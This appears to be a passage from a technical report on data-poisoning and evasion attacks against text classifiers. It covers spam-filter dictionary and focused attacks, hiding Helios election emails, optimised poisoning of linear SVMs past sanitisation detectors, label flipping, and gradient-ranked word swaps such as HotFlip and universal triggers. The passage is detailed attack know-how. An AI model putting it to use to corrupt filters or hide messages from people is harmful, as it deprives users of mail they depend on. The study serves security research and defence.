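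Each of Graham-Cumming's filler messages had a header copied from a real spam and a body of one random eight-letter string, such as HLAHEJGE. The header made sure that the filter classified the message as spam, and the filter automatically retrained on its own classifications. He ran 10,075 of his own emails through it, 3,417 of them spam. Without the attack, it caught 99.80% of the spam, missing about seven messages. With 100 filler messages for each real spam, or 341,700 in all, it missed 101 but misclassified fewer legitimate emails. The copied headers probably limited the damage, because training on them kept reinforcing the header tokens of real spam while the words in the body lost weight.

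That is about 34 planted messages per genuine one, for a gain of less than three percentage points. Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable".

Five months later he helped to find an easier attack on his own filter. POPFile counted every repetition of a word, whereas SpamBayes only recorded whether the word was present. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, took a spam that POPFile had caught and added the word "one" to it 1,000 times. In that user's mail, "one" had a probability of 0.536 for ham and 0.464 for spam, which favours ham by only 1.15 to 1. POPFile applied that ratio once for each of the 1,000 repetitions, which gives about 10⁶² to 1 in favour of ham. The rest of the message favoured spam by about 5,800 to 1, so POPFile classified it as ham.

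The attack is evasion until the user corrects the filter's mistake, which turns it into poisoning. Telling POPFile that the message is spam adds 1,000 to the spam count of "one". Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three spams padded with "thanks", "next" and "end", again 1,000 times each, and reclassified all three as spam. POPFile then rejected a real email in which a correspondent gave thanks for a message and promised to look at it next week. They had picked the three words from that email, and it was the only one they tested. Still, the result supports Postini's claim that a conscientious user can help the attacker by correcting the filter, at least if the filter counts repetitions. Capping the number of times a word counts per message would remove the weakness.

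### How SpamBayes turns counts into a verdict

Against a filter that ignores repetition, the attacker has to send more different words instead of more copies of one word. Nelson and colleagues tried this on SpamBayes in 2008. They chose it because it relied on machine learning alone and had more than 700,000 downloads. The filters BogoFilter and SpamAssassin used much the same learning method, though in SpamAssassin it was one component among several.

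SpamBayes first gives each word w a raw score, the same ratio as in the earlier "dessert was great" example:

P(w) = r_S(w) / [r_S(w) + r_H(w)]

Here r_S(w) is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain w, and r_H(w) is the share of ham messages that do, so a score near 1 points to spam. A word that has appeared in only one or two messages would get an extreme score on thin evidence, so SpamBayes mixes in a prior guess x with a strength s:

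f(w) = [s x + N(w) P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

where N(w) is the number of training messages with the word. To classify a new message, it ignores words with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and takes up to 150 of the rest, starting with those furthest from 0.5. It combines these n scores by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent tests:

U = 1 − C(−2 Σ ln f(w))

V = 1 − C(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

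I = (1 + U − V) / 2

Here C is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. U is close to 1 when the words look spammy, and V is close to 1 when they look innocent. If a message contains strong evidence of both kinds, U and V are both near 0 and the message score I is near 0.5. By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if I is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. An unsure label on a legitimate email is almost as bad as a spam label, because the user either misses the email or has to sort through the unsure messages by hand.

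Suppose the training set has 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and the attacker adds 101 emails labelled spam, or 1% of the new total. Each added email contains all the words below.

| Messages with the word before the attack | Raw score before | Raw score after |
|---|---|---|
| none | undefined (the prior x applies) | 1.00 |
| 20 ham, 0 spam | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| 100 ham, 0 spam | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 500 ham, 50 spam | 0.09 | 0.23 |

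After the attack, each listed word appears in at least 101 of 5,101 spam messages, or about 2%. Its raw score is above 0.5 unless it also appears in at least 2% of ham, and most words in any language are rarer than that. Common words are harder to shift because they already appear in hundreds of ham messages, but an ordinary email also contains names, places and technical terms that were rare in the training data before the attack.

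An email with one common word from the last row of the table and three rare words from the second shows how the attack affects a whole message. With s = 1 and x = 0.5, both made up for the example, the attack raises the common word's smoothed score from 0.09 to 0.23 and each rare word's from 0.02 to 0.83. The message score rises from almost 0 to 0.83, so SpamBayes labels the email unsure instead of ham. With eight of the rare words instead of three, the score after the attack is 0.97, and SpamBayes files the email as spam.

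### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues began with an attacker who knows only what language the victim reads and puts an entire dictionary in each email. Their first word list was the 98,568-word English dictionary from the spelling checker Aspell. The second held the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. About 61,000 words were on both lists, but only the Usenet list had the slang and common misspellings that people use in email. They also simulated an ideal attack containing every possible word.

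They trained SpamBayes on samples of the TREC 2005 corpus, half ham and half spam, and tested it on held-out messages. At a poisoning rate of 1%, or 101 attack emails added to 10,000 genuine messages, the Usenet attack caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of ham. The Aspell attack did clearly less damage, and the ideal attack quickly led the filter to label all ham as spam. They judged that at 1% most users would gain nothing from the filter. This would help a spammer, because users who switch off the filter see all the spam.

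*Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008), a thesis by a member of the group, varied the training set between 2,000 and 10,000 messages and the share of spam between 50% and 90%. Neither change made much difference. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) added a shorter Usenet list of 25,000 words, which also made the filter unusable at 1%.

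The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because it counts messages rather than tokens. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the 204 Usenet emails held 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original messages together, or 86% of the total, and the Aspell emails held 7 times as many. By those figures, an average genuine email had slightly under 300 tokens, and one dictionary email was as long as about 300 genuine ones. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge the difference in tokens but reply that the number of messages is easier to notice. That seems doubtful for a mail administrator, who can quickly set a size limit. In Nelson and colleagues' own test, a defence that measures a message's effect before training on it caught every dictionary email.

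Hand-sorting does not keep these emails out, because they really are spam. Barreno doubts that anyone but the most sophisticated user could tell which spam messages might damage the filter.

### Why the attacker did not have to search

Nelson and colleagues also explained why such crude messages work so well. They describe what the attacker knows about the next legitimate email as a list p, which gives the probability that each word will appear in it. He writes one attack message a, the victim trains on it as spam, and a new legitimate message m arrives. The attacker's problem is to

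maximise E[Iₐ(m)] over all possible messages a

where Iₐ(m) is the score that SpamBayes gives m after training on a, and E is the average over messages drawn according to p.

Two facts make the problem trivial, even though tens of thousands of possible words allow an enormous number of possible messages. First, word scores don't interact. The score of "invoice" depends on how many spam and ham messages there are and on how many of them contain "invoice". Adding "meeting" to the attack message changes none of these numbers. In the earlier logistic regression example, by contrast, adding "great" to a planted review nearly doubled the push on "dessert".

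Second, the message score I never falls when a word score f(w) rises. For a fixed set of words, this follows from the formulas. A higher f(w) makes −2 Σ ln f(w) smaller, which raises U, and makes −2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)) larger, which lowers V. Both changes raise I.

So adding a word to the attack message may help the attacker and never hurts him, whatever else the message contains. If he knows nothing about the next email, he should include every word, and a dictionary is a practical approximation. If he knows the exact email he wants to block, a short message containing that email's words is enough. The dictionary attack and the focused attack described below are the same solution with different values of p.

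The discreteness of text does not hinder an attacker in this position. He decides separately whether to include each word, and including it is always the best choice. Including a fraction of a word would never be better, so the relaxed problem, which allows fractions, has the same solution as the real one. This holds because of how SpamBayes learns and because messages have no length limit. Nelson and colleagues expected that an attacker with partial knowledge and limited space could also derive a best message, but left that problem to future work.

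### The focused attack

A company can try to block a rival's bid without disabling the customer's whole filter. It sends the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and employees, so that SpamBayes learns to associate those words with spam. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack.

The experiment used 20 legitimate emails, picked at random from the TREC corpus, as targets, with a fresh inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam, for each one. The simulated attacker had a fixed chance of guessing each word of the target and put the correct guesses into attack emails with headers taken from real spam. With 300 attack emails and a 30% chance of guessing each word, SpamBayes classified 60% of the targets differently, or about 12 of the 20. A well-informed attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

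An attacker with only partial knowledge can still be effective, because guessing a word raises its score far more than missing it lowers the score. Suppose a word appears in 50 of 2,500 ham messages and 50 of 2,500 spam messages, for a raw score of 0.50. If the 300 attack emails contain it, the score rises to 0.86. If they don't, it falls only to 0.47, because the word now appears in a slightly smaller share of a larger spam pile. Graham-Cumming's one-word messages relied only on this second, much weaker effect, which helps explain why he needed hundreds of thousands of them.

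The exact success rate is less certain. The 2008 paper reports that with 100 attack emails and a 50% chance of guessing each word, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time. Barreno's thesis, dated a month later, reports a rate of nearly 100% with 100 emails and half the words known. It also reports that with 300 emails and half the words known, SpamBayes changed its verdict on every target and labelled 75% of them spam. Barreno averaged over 200 runs and used a different spam header for each attack email, checking that the technical fields matched the body. His thesis gives the inbox size as 10,000 messages in some places and 5,000 in another. The headers may account for some of the gap, but the two accounts describe nearly the same experiment and differ threefold, so both numbers are best treated as approximate. In both accounts, the attack gets stronger as the attacker guesses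 more words.

The focused attack is also harder to detect than the dictionary attack. Its emails can be of normal length, and they affect how the filter classifies a message that has not yet arrived, so the defence that caught every dictionary email could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam.

### Hiding election emails from voters

The attacker's main problem in a focused attack is guessing the words of a future email. Automated emails make this easy because they follow a template. *Reverse Bayesian poisoning* (Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz, 2017) applied the attack to Helios, an online voting system whose users include an international association of cryptographers. Helios emails each voter a web address, a voter ID and a password. A voter who never sees that email cannot vote, and Helios takes no further action when someone doesn't vote.

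The group trained the spam filter Bogofilter on the Enron corpus with added spam, sometimes using more than 11,000 messages. They then wrote 50 attack emails by alternating words from genuine Helios emails with words typical of spam. One email included the passage "Reapportionment Helios Reply How Syndicate to Wholesale Vote Return". Each had 115 words, the average length of a real Helios message. The group trained Bogofilter on the attack emails one at a time, always labelled as spam. After each one, they tested the filter on 12 genuine emails, three from each of four invented elections.

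The spam probability of the genuine emails climbed steeply after a few attack emails. With 11,000 training messages, the attack could push official emails above Bogofilter's default spam threshold of 99%, at a poisoning rate of at most 50 in 11,050, or about 0.45%. A larger training set weakened the attack, but even with the full corpus, fewer than 50 emails were enough in some cases. The 50 attack emails contained 5,750 words in total, about a sixteenth of the length of a single Usenet dictionary email.

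By the reasoning that applies to SpamBayes, the spammy half of each attack email doesn't raise the scores of the Helios words. It is there to get the victim to label the email as spam, since he might otherwise take it for a garbled notice from the election office. An attacker who doesn't control labels can therefore use some words to influence the filter and others to influence the person who trains it. Bogofilter can also be set to retrain on its own classifications, in which case the attack emails can enter the training set as spam without any action by the victim.

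Jonker and colleagues were testing feasibility, and they list the experiment's assumptions. They tried one filter, ran it directly on the emails without a working mail system, and assumed that the attacker knows the template and that the victim marks every attack email as spam. The average scores they plotted for each election are less informative than a count of how many of the 12 emails Bogofilter would have hidden. The training data probably also helped the attack, because Enron collapsed years before Helios existed, so Bogofilter had never seen a Helios email labelled as ham. If a voter had received and kept several Helios emails, words like "Helios" and "ballot" would have had some protection. Putting the sender on a list of trusted addresses would block the attack, because that overrides the word scores.

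The group did not test Gmail, for fear of training its shared filters to hide emails from real elections.

### From inboxes to opinions

Spam filters are unusually convenient for this kind of attacker. The victim collects whatever arrives, the attacker can predict the label, and an email can be as long as the sender likes. A company that trains a sentiment classifier on public posts takes more steps between the text and the model, and any of them can spoil a planted post. Cleaning may delete it, a labeller may not give it the label the attacker wanted, and feature extraction, such as counting words, may drop the words the attack depends on.

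Newell, Potharaju and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practicality of Integrity Attacks on Document-Level Sentiment Analysis*, objected that earlier poisoning studies used synthetic or already processed data, and so skipped the usual cleaning, labeling and feature extraction. They adapted existing attacks to work against a victim who takes these steps, and demonstrated them on two sets of Twitter posts and one Android dataset. They call these integrity attacks, but the aim was to lower the classifier's accuracy, so in this report's terms they were availability attacks. The study extends the evidence beyond email and shows that ordinary data preparation alone did not stop an attacker who had planned for it.

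Short posts also limit what an attacker can do with a dictionary. In 2014 Twitter limited posts to 140 characters, or about 23 words. Suppose someone scored positive and negative posts the way SpamBayes scores ham and spam, and an attacker tried to make 90,000 words look negative by spreading them over planted negative posts. Each word would appear in only one planted post in about 3,900. If a word occurred in 0.4% of genuine positive posts and in no genuine negative ones, its raw score could not rise above 0.06 however many posts the attacker planted, because each planted post would add to the total that every word's negative count is divided by, but would raise the counts of only 23 words.

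If he put the same 23 words in every planted post instead, a poisoning rate of 1% would raise the same word's score to 0.83, as in the email example. So a length limit prevents the dictionary attack but not the focused attack. The attacker also has to choose which words to include, because each one takes up limited space.

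## Experiments that optimise word counts against linear classifiers

Many defenders use data sanitization, which removes suspicious examples before training. Like a length limit, this can force an attacker to choose his words. If a defender discards every email that is too far from the average of its class, dictionary emails are discarded first. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, an email that contains every word once is at a squared distance of nearly 5,000 from a typical email, compared with about 100 for an ordinary email with 100 different words. To stay within the limit, an attacker has to find the words that do the most damage relative to the distance they add.

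Steinhardt and colleagues treated the attacker's choice of poisoned texts as an optimisation problem. Their victim trains a linear SVM on bags of words. The attacker can't change existing texts but can add new ones, choosing the words and label of each. He wants the trained model to make as many mistakes as possible on ordinary texts, so this is an availability attack.

### Finding the worst permitted text

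The defender in this study applies two limits. The "sphere" limit removes texts too far from the average of their class. The "slab" limit measures distance only along the line joining the two class averages, so it catches texts that are extreme in the direction that separates, for example, positive reviews from negative ones. The defender knows the true averages of the clean data, which no real defender does.

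An SVM gives each text a score z, and its loss on a text with label y (+1 or −1) is max(0, 1 − yz). The loss is zero when the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and it grows without limit as the score moves in the wrong direction.

The attacker's problem is bilevel because he wants a high loss on the test texts, while the victim minimises the loss on the training texts. Steinhardt and colleagues replaced the first quantity with the second. In a large dataset, the loss on test texts is close to the loss on clean training texts. That loss can't exceed the total loss on the clean and planted texts together, because no text has a negative loss. The attacker can therefore try to maximise the same total that the victim minimises. For any weights w, an upper limit on this total is

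U(w) = average loss on the clean texts + ε × the largest loss of any permitted text

where ε is the poisoning rate, here the number of planted texts divided by the number of clean ones. The algorithm looks for the weights that make U as small as possible, and produces an attack along the way:

1. Start with every weight at zero.
2. Find the permitted text and label with the largest loss under the current weights, and add them to the attack.
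3. Move the weights a small step in the direction that reduces U, which means fitting both the clean texts and the new planted one a little better.
4. Repeat until the attack has as many texts as the poisoning rate allows.

Suppose that partway through, "dull" has a weight of −2, "boring" −1.5 and "great" 2, and that a permitted text contains at most two different words, once each. The text with the highest loss is "dull boring" with a positive label, which has a score of −3.5 and a loss of 4.5. "Great" with a negative label has a loss of 3. The attacker plants "dull boring", and the update raises both of its weights, say by 1. (Real steps are much smaller, and the clean reviews pull the other way.) The loss of "dull boring" is now 2.5, so the attacker next plants "great" with a negative label. Over many rounds, the attack pushes the weights of whichever words currently distinguish the classes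 toward zero.

This method works for text because the attacker never needs a gradient with respect to a word. For any one text, the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, and the maximum of any number of convex functions, even infinitely many, is also convex. So U is convex in the weights whatever texts are permitted, and small steps lead towards its minimum. Steinhardt and colleagues also proved that if the attacker solves step 2 exactly every time, the gap between the total loss he causes and the theoretical ceiling shrinks towards zero as he plants more texts.

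### Where whole numbers return

The difficulty with discrete words now arises in step 2. Finding the worst text within the sphere and slab limits is a quadratic program if word counts can be fractions, and software solves such problems quickly. Requiring whole-number counts makes it an integer quadratic program, which can take far more computation.

The Enron spam dataset in this study has 4,137 emails, 30% of them spam, and 5,166 different words. At this size, the commercial solver Gurobi could find emails with whole-number word counts that were approximately the most damaging permitted. The IMDB training set has 25,000 reviews and 89,527 different words, and Gurobi could not solve the problem even approximately. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore allowed fractional word counts for IMDB and converted them to whole numbers by randomized rounding.

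Even with this cruder method, the IMDB attack raised the error rate from 12% to 23% by planting 750 reviews, a poisoning rate of 3%. On both datasets, the relaxation and the approximate search kept the attack well below the theoretical upper bound.

Images were much harder to attack under the same defence. Steinhardt and colleagues tested two image classifiers, one to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and the other dogs from fish. Even at a poisoning rate of 30%, no attack they tried raised either classifier's error above 4%, and they calculated upper bounds on the error of 7% and 10%.

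The usual gradient attack "does not apply to discrete data" such as word counts. Even on images, it did less damage than the paper's own attack and seemed to get stuck in local optima. In these experiments, at least, discreteness ruled out the weaker attack.

### Five detectors

Koh and colleagues continued this work in a 2018 study, which the journal *Machine Learning* published in 2022. Their defender is more realistic because he has to calculate his limits from data that already include the planted texts. He can choose from five detectors, each of which removes the 5% of texts in each class that it ranks as most suspicious. The attacker doesn't know which detector the defender will use, so Koh and colleagues ran every attack against each detector separately and judged the attack by its worst result.

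| Detector | What it removes | How the attack gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Texts far from their class average | The attacker only considers texts within the limit |
| Slab | Texts far from their class average along the line between the two averages | The attacker only considers texts within the limit |
| Loss | Texts that a model trained on all the data fits badly | The planted texts resemble each other, so the model has more reason to fit them |
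| SVD | Texts that don't fit the main patterns of variation in the data | A large enough group of similar texts becomes one of those patterns |
| k-NN | Texts whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away | The neighbours are other planted texts |

The last three detectors work well on errors that arise independently, such as garbled emails, because such errors rarely resemble each other. But an attacker can make a planted text look normal to these detectors, even if it is unlike any genuine text, by planting several more like it.

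This tactic is harder to use when word counts must be whole numbers, because randomized rounding makes copies of the same text differ. Koh and colleagues reduced the problem by inserting each rounded text two or three times.

Their correction for the distance that rounding adds penalises fractional counts but not whole ones, so the optimiser tended to return counts that were already close to whole numbers and needed less rounding. The correction increased the error that one of their attacks caused on Enron by a few percentage points.

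### Three ways to choose the counts

Koh and colleagues developed three attacks that all allow fractional word counts during optimisation and round them at the end. The attacks differ in how they handle the victim's training.

The influence attack is the gradient method from image poisoning, except that it brings the text back within the detectors' limits after each step. The gradient method can work on text if the attacker treats word counts as continuous until the end. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the improved version of the attack raised the Enron error from 3% to 13%. A basic version, close to earlier gradient attacks, never raised the error above 10%, even at a poisoning rate of 3%. The improved version optimises two texts, one for each class, instead of every planted text separately. It also includes the rounding correction and smooths the SVM's loss, because the sharp corner in the original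 loss gives uninformative gradients. The attack was too slow to run on IMDB.

The KKT attack, named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for an optimum, works backwards. The attacker first decides which weights he wants the victim to learn, called decoy parameters, and then looks for texts that would produce them. Training ends where the gradient of the loss is zero, so the planted texts must satisfy

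g + λw − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋ = 0

Here w stands for the decoy weights, and g is the average gradient of the clean texts at those weights. The term λw comes from regularization, a penalty on large weights. The planted texts with positive and negative labels have word counts x₊ and x₋ and poisoning rates ε₊ and ε₋. The equation holds when both planted texts have a positive loss or lie at the point where the loss reaches zero.

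The unknown word counts appear in the equation only multiplied by fixed numbers. So once the attacker has chosen a split between the two labels, finding the counts that come closest to satisfying the equation is a convex problem, which he can solve without retraining the model at every step.

To get decoy weights, Koh and colleagues added copies of some test texts with flipped labels to the clean data, then trained a model on the combined set. They tried 48 sets of decoy weights for Enron and 18 for IMDB, each with seven different splits between the labels. The attack could work even if the victim model didn't learn the decoy weights exactly.

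The min-max attack adds to the 2017 algorithm the rule that a planted text must have a low loss under the decoy weights. The original algorithm looks for texts with the largest possible loss, which the victim's model may never learn to fit. If it doesn't, the texts do little damage and the loss detector can easily find them. On Enron, the loss detector limited the attack without this rule to an error of 10.0%. With the rule, the attack reached an error of 23.7% against every detector.

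| Attack | Enron error | IMDB error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 11.9% | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | not run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The poisoning rate was 3%, or about 124 emails on Enron and 750 reviews on IMDB. The influence attack did somewhat better on Enron, reaching 21% to 23%, when it recalculated the detectors' limits as it ran.

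These results also give a rough idea of how much the need for whole word counts weakens the attack. The loss detector reduced the error from the influence attack on Enron by a few percentage points, which Koh and colleagues attribute to rounding. Rounding occasionally turns a count of 0.01 into 1, and if the word has a large weight, the text's loss jumps and the detector removes it. The reduction is small compared with the 15 to 20 points of error that the attack adds.

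Koh and colleagues point to the way the model measures error to explain why 3% of the data can cause so many mistakes. If the victim could minimise the number of texts it gets wrong, an attacker with 3% of the data could add at most about 3.1 percentage points to the training error. Minimising the number of mistakes is computationally hard, so an SVM minimises a convex substitute. One planted text can add any amount to that substitute, unless a detector limits how extreme the text can be.

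### Why emails are easier to poison than digits

These experiments found text easier to poison than images, the opposite of what we would expect if discreteness protected classifiers. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason. They ran the three attacks above and a fourth, the model-targeted attack, on several datasets without detectors, and recorded the most damage any attack did.

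They then compared the damage with two ratios. Each uses the scores that a clean model gives to the examples:

- Gap is the difference between the average scores of the two classes.
- Spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class.
- Reach is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that a planted example could have.

| Task | Clean error | Increase at 3% poisoning | Gap ÷ spread | Gap ÷ reach |
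|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs or fish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| IMDB reviews | 11.9% | 19.1 points | 2.57 | 0.002 |

The figures are for SVMs. The attacks were too slow to run on IMDB, so Suya and colleagues took that increase from Koh and colleagues, whose attacks had to get past detectors. (The errors that Koh and colleagues report, 11.9% and 29.2%, give an increase of 17.3 points instead of 19.1.)

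The last column shows the largest difference between text and images. A pixel can't be brighter than 1, and a genuine digit already uses much of that range, so a planted digit can't be far more extreme than a real one. Its reach is only about four times the gap between the classes. A genuine email contains a small fraction of the vocabulary, and most of those words appear only once or twice. A planted email can contain every word that points to spam, each repeated up to its highest count in any single email in the data. The reach is about 100 times the gap on Enron and about 500 times on IMDB.

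A planted text with an extreme score and the wrong label has a large loss, and the victim's model has to change a lot to reduce it. The dictionary attack also exploited the freedom to put far more words in an email than anyone normally would. Steinhardt and colleagues had suggested similarly that IMDB's many irrelevant words give the attacker more freedom without moving the two classes further apart.

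Suya and colleagues proved that a linear classifier's error after poisoning can't exceed the clean model's average loss plus ε times the loss of an example as extreme as the reach allows. A small reach therefore limits the damage, but an attack may still fail when the reach is large. Their evidence from the datasets themselves is only a correlation, as they acknowledge, and comes from few datasets.

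The researchers ruled out one simpler explanation, that classifiers are easier to poison when their error rate is already high. When they removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary between spam and non-spam, the error rate before poisoning fell to 0.2%, but the attack still added 33.1 points. On Adult, a table of census data, the error rate before poisoning was 21.5%, and the attacks added only 3.2 points.

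Sanitization helps in the way this explanation predicts, but only slightly. With the sphere and slab limits on Enron, the reach shrank to about nine times the gap, and the error from the best attack fell from 34.8% to 28.8%.

### Did the planted examples correspond to real texts?

Suya and colleagues criticise in passing the evaluations by Steinhardt and colleagues and by Koh and colleagues for "generating invalid poisoning points". The criticism seems to apply more to images than to text. Steinhardt and colleagues say they ignored constraints on valid inputs in their image experiments for simplicity, so a planted digit could contain a pixel brighter than white. In their text experiments, both groups converted every word count to a non-negative whole number, so an attacker could write a document with those counts.

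In their Enron experiments, Suya and colleagues required each word's value to lie between the smallest and largest values in the data. That rule alone would allow an email with 2.3 copies of a word. If they didn't also round the counts, the increase of 31.9 points may include damage that no real email could cause.

The back-gradient attack that Muñoz-González and colleagues ran on a spam filter has the same problem. Their general description of the attack restricts changes to each planted example to a permitted set, which could in principle be defined to require whole words. But their spam data record only whether a word is present, and a gradient step on such a feature gives a value like 0.4, which no email has. They don't explain how to turn the result into an email, so their spam results are weaker evidence about real messages than the results with rounded counts.

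### Label flipping

An attacker can avoid choosing words by giving genuine texts the wrong labels. Every planted text is then valid and reads naturally, and the discreteness of words makes no difference. If this worked as well as optimising the words, the earlier methods would be unnecessary.

Label flipping did much worse against sanitized data. Steinhardt and colleagues planted copies of clean texts with the opposite label, keeping only those within the sphere and slab limits, and the attack failed on both Enron and IMDB. Koh and colleagues tried a more selective version called alfa, which looks for wrongly labelled texts that the clean model fits badly but the poisoned model would fit well. They made the attack easier by giving the attacker the test texts and running only the L2 detector. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the Enron error rose by just two percentage points.

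Genuine texts have ordinary scores, so even a mislabelled one affects the model only about as much as a normal training example. An optimised text has a much larger effect. Koh and colleagues concluded that when the defender sanitizes the data, an attacker needs to control the text as well as the label to do much damage with a few examples.

Recent results on images are similar. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipped randomly chosen labels in training sets of 8,000 pictures, without sanitization. On handwritten digits, flipping 5% of the labels reduced the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.4 percentage points, and flipping 20% reduced it by 7.1. A linear SVM trained on pictures of clothing lost 5.2 points when 5% of the labels were flipped, the only case in which the loss of accuracy exceeded the share of flipped labels.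 Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.8 points on either dataset.

All of these attacks aim to raise the overall error rate. An attacker who targets a single text may need far fewer label flips. Gupta and colleagues found that changing two labels was enough for a classifier to misread a particular digit.

### What the attacker needs

An attacker who wanted to repeat the Enron and IMDB results would need several advantages, the first of which is control over the labels. Koh and colleagues note that a human expert might not give the planted texts the labels the attacker assigns, and their attacks also choose how many texts to plant in each class. This requirement rules out an attacker who can only send spam, but not one who posts starred reviews or supplies a whole dataset.

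The attacker also has to know a great deal about the victim. In both studies, he has the clean training data and knows how the victim will train the model. Koh and colleagues also give him the test set. Both groups justify this as a worst-case test of security, since a defence shouldn't depend on keeping such details secret. A real attacker would more likely have to collect similar data himself and use it to build his attack. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe this case, but neither of the other groups tested it on text.

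Koh and colleagues also tested attacks when the attacker is wrong about the model. They ran attacks designed for one level of regularization against an Enron classifier with a tenth as much. Against the L2 detector, the min-max attack still caused 22% error, while the influence attack caused less than 10%. They also tried a victim that used logistic regression instead of an SVM, and one that went through the training data only once. The attacks remained effective against four of the detectors, but the loss detector prevented much of the damage. That detector uses the victim's own model to judge each text, so an attacker who guesses the model wrong can't be sure which texts will pass.

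The model also has to be linear, or at least have a convex loss. Training then has a single best outcome that the attacker can predict, and every word contributes to the score separately. A neural network can reach different weights each time the victim trains it. Koh and colleagues warn that an attack might succeed with one random starting point and fail with another, and they leave open whether their methods would work on such models.

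Finally, the attacks rely on nobody checking the data by hand. The planted texts are lists of words with counts chosen by an optimiser, and on Enron and IMDB each text appears two or three times. Anyone who opened one of the 750 planted reviews would probably find a jumble of words instead of an opinion about a film. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that a defender could use a language model to filter out such texts.

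## Experiments that use gradients to rank replacement words

Neural networks lack the properties that made linear classifiers predictable, so researchers who attack them usually use the gradient only to choose which words to try. They use it to rank the possible replacements for a word, substitute one of the highest-ranked, and recalculate the gradient.

### Ranking swaps instead of taking steps

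The technique comes from research on evasion. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a news classifier that reads text one character at a time. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. Trying every character in every position of a 200-character article, with an alphabet of 70, would mean testing 13,800 swaps. HotFlip estimates the effect of all of them with one forward and one backward pass through the classifier.

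For a model that uses embeddings, the estimate is the first-order score:

score = (e_new − e_old) · g

Here e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the current token and its replacement, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to e_old. Suppose the current word is "great", with the embedding (0.7, 0.4) from the earlier example, and g is (2, −1). The score is −0.7 for replacing it with "dessert" (0.2, 0.1) and −1.1 for replacing it with "was" (0.0, 0.1), so an attacker who wants to lower the loss would try "was" first. Because e_old · g is the same for every candidate, the ranking depends only on e_new · g.

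Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search to make several changes to a text. After each swap, they kept the ten most promising versions and calculated a new gradient for each, so later scores reflected earlier swaps. They changed at most 10% of the characters and fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, counting only mistakes it made with at least 90% confidence. Human readers' accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

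Whole words were much harder to attack than characters. To preserve the meaning of film-review sentences, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and did not replace common function words. With one or two swaps, they fooled the classifier on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had originally classified correctly. They point out that a character-based model computes an embedding for any string, including misspellings, so its possible inputs lie closer together than the words in a fixed vocabulary. The result supports the idea that gaps between words protect a classifier, although the restrictions on replacements also limited the attack.

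Without those rules, word swaps can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a few words that would mislead a sentiment classifier when placed in front of any review. They started with "the the the", averaged the gradient over a batch of reviews, and used it to replace the words one at a time. They excluded sentiment words such as "awful" from the search, which produced "zoning tapping fiennes". This phrase cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also tried a form of projected gradient descent, but ranking real words converged faster. The later paper *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) argues that simple checks can easily detect such ungrammatical phrases.

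### Checking the best candidates

The first-order score can rank the wrong word first, as in the earlier example with words at 0, 1 and 3. The 2019 trigger search therefore kept several of the best-scoring tokens for each position and ran the model on them to find the actual loss.

In *Make Text Unlearnable*, Li, Liu and Gao (2023) swapped single words in film-review sentences to lower the loss of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. They compared the estimated change in loss with the actual change, and the few figures they give show how far off the score can be.

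| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Actual change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.6931 | 0.6833 | −0.0098 | −0.0004 |
| Trained on a planted pattern, first case | 0.4457 | 0.0782 | −0.3675 | −0.0012 |
| Trained on a planted pattern, second case | 0.4905 | 0.0714 | −0.4191 | −0.0379 |

The estimates have the right sign but are too small by factors of about 11 to 300. Part of the error may come from the formula that Li and colleagues used, which omits the old word's embedding. This omission changes the size of the estimates but not the ranking of candidates. An attacker could still rank words correctly if every estimate were too small by the same factor. But in the last two rows, two swaps with similar real effects have estimates that differ by a factor of about 30. If such errors also occur among the candidates for a single position, the best word could easily be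 some way down the list.

### Looking one training step ahead

Wallace and colleagues adapted this method to poisoning in their 2020 study. Instead of following the victim's whole training process, they look one step ahead, which is called unrolling one step:

w′ = w − η ∇w T(x, w)

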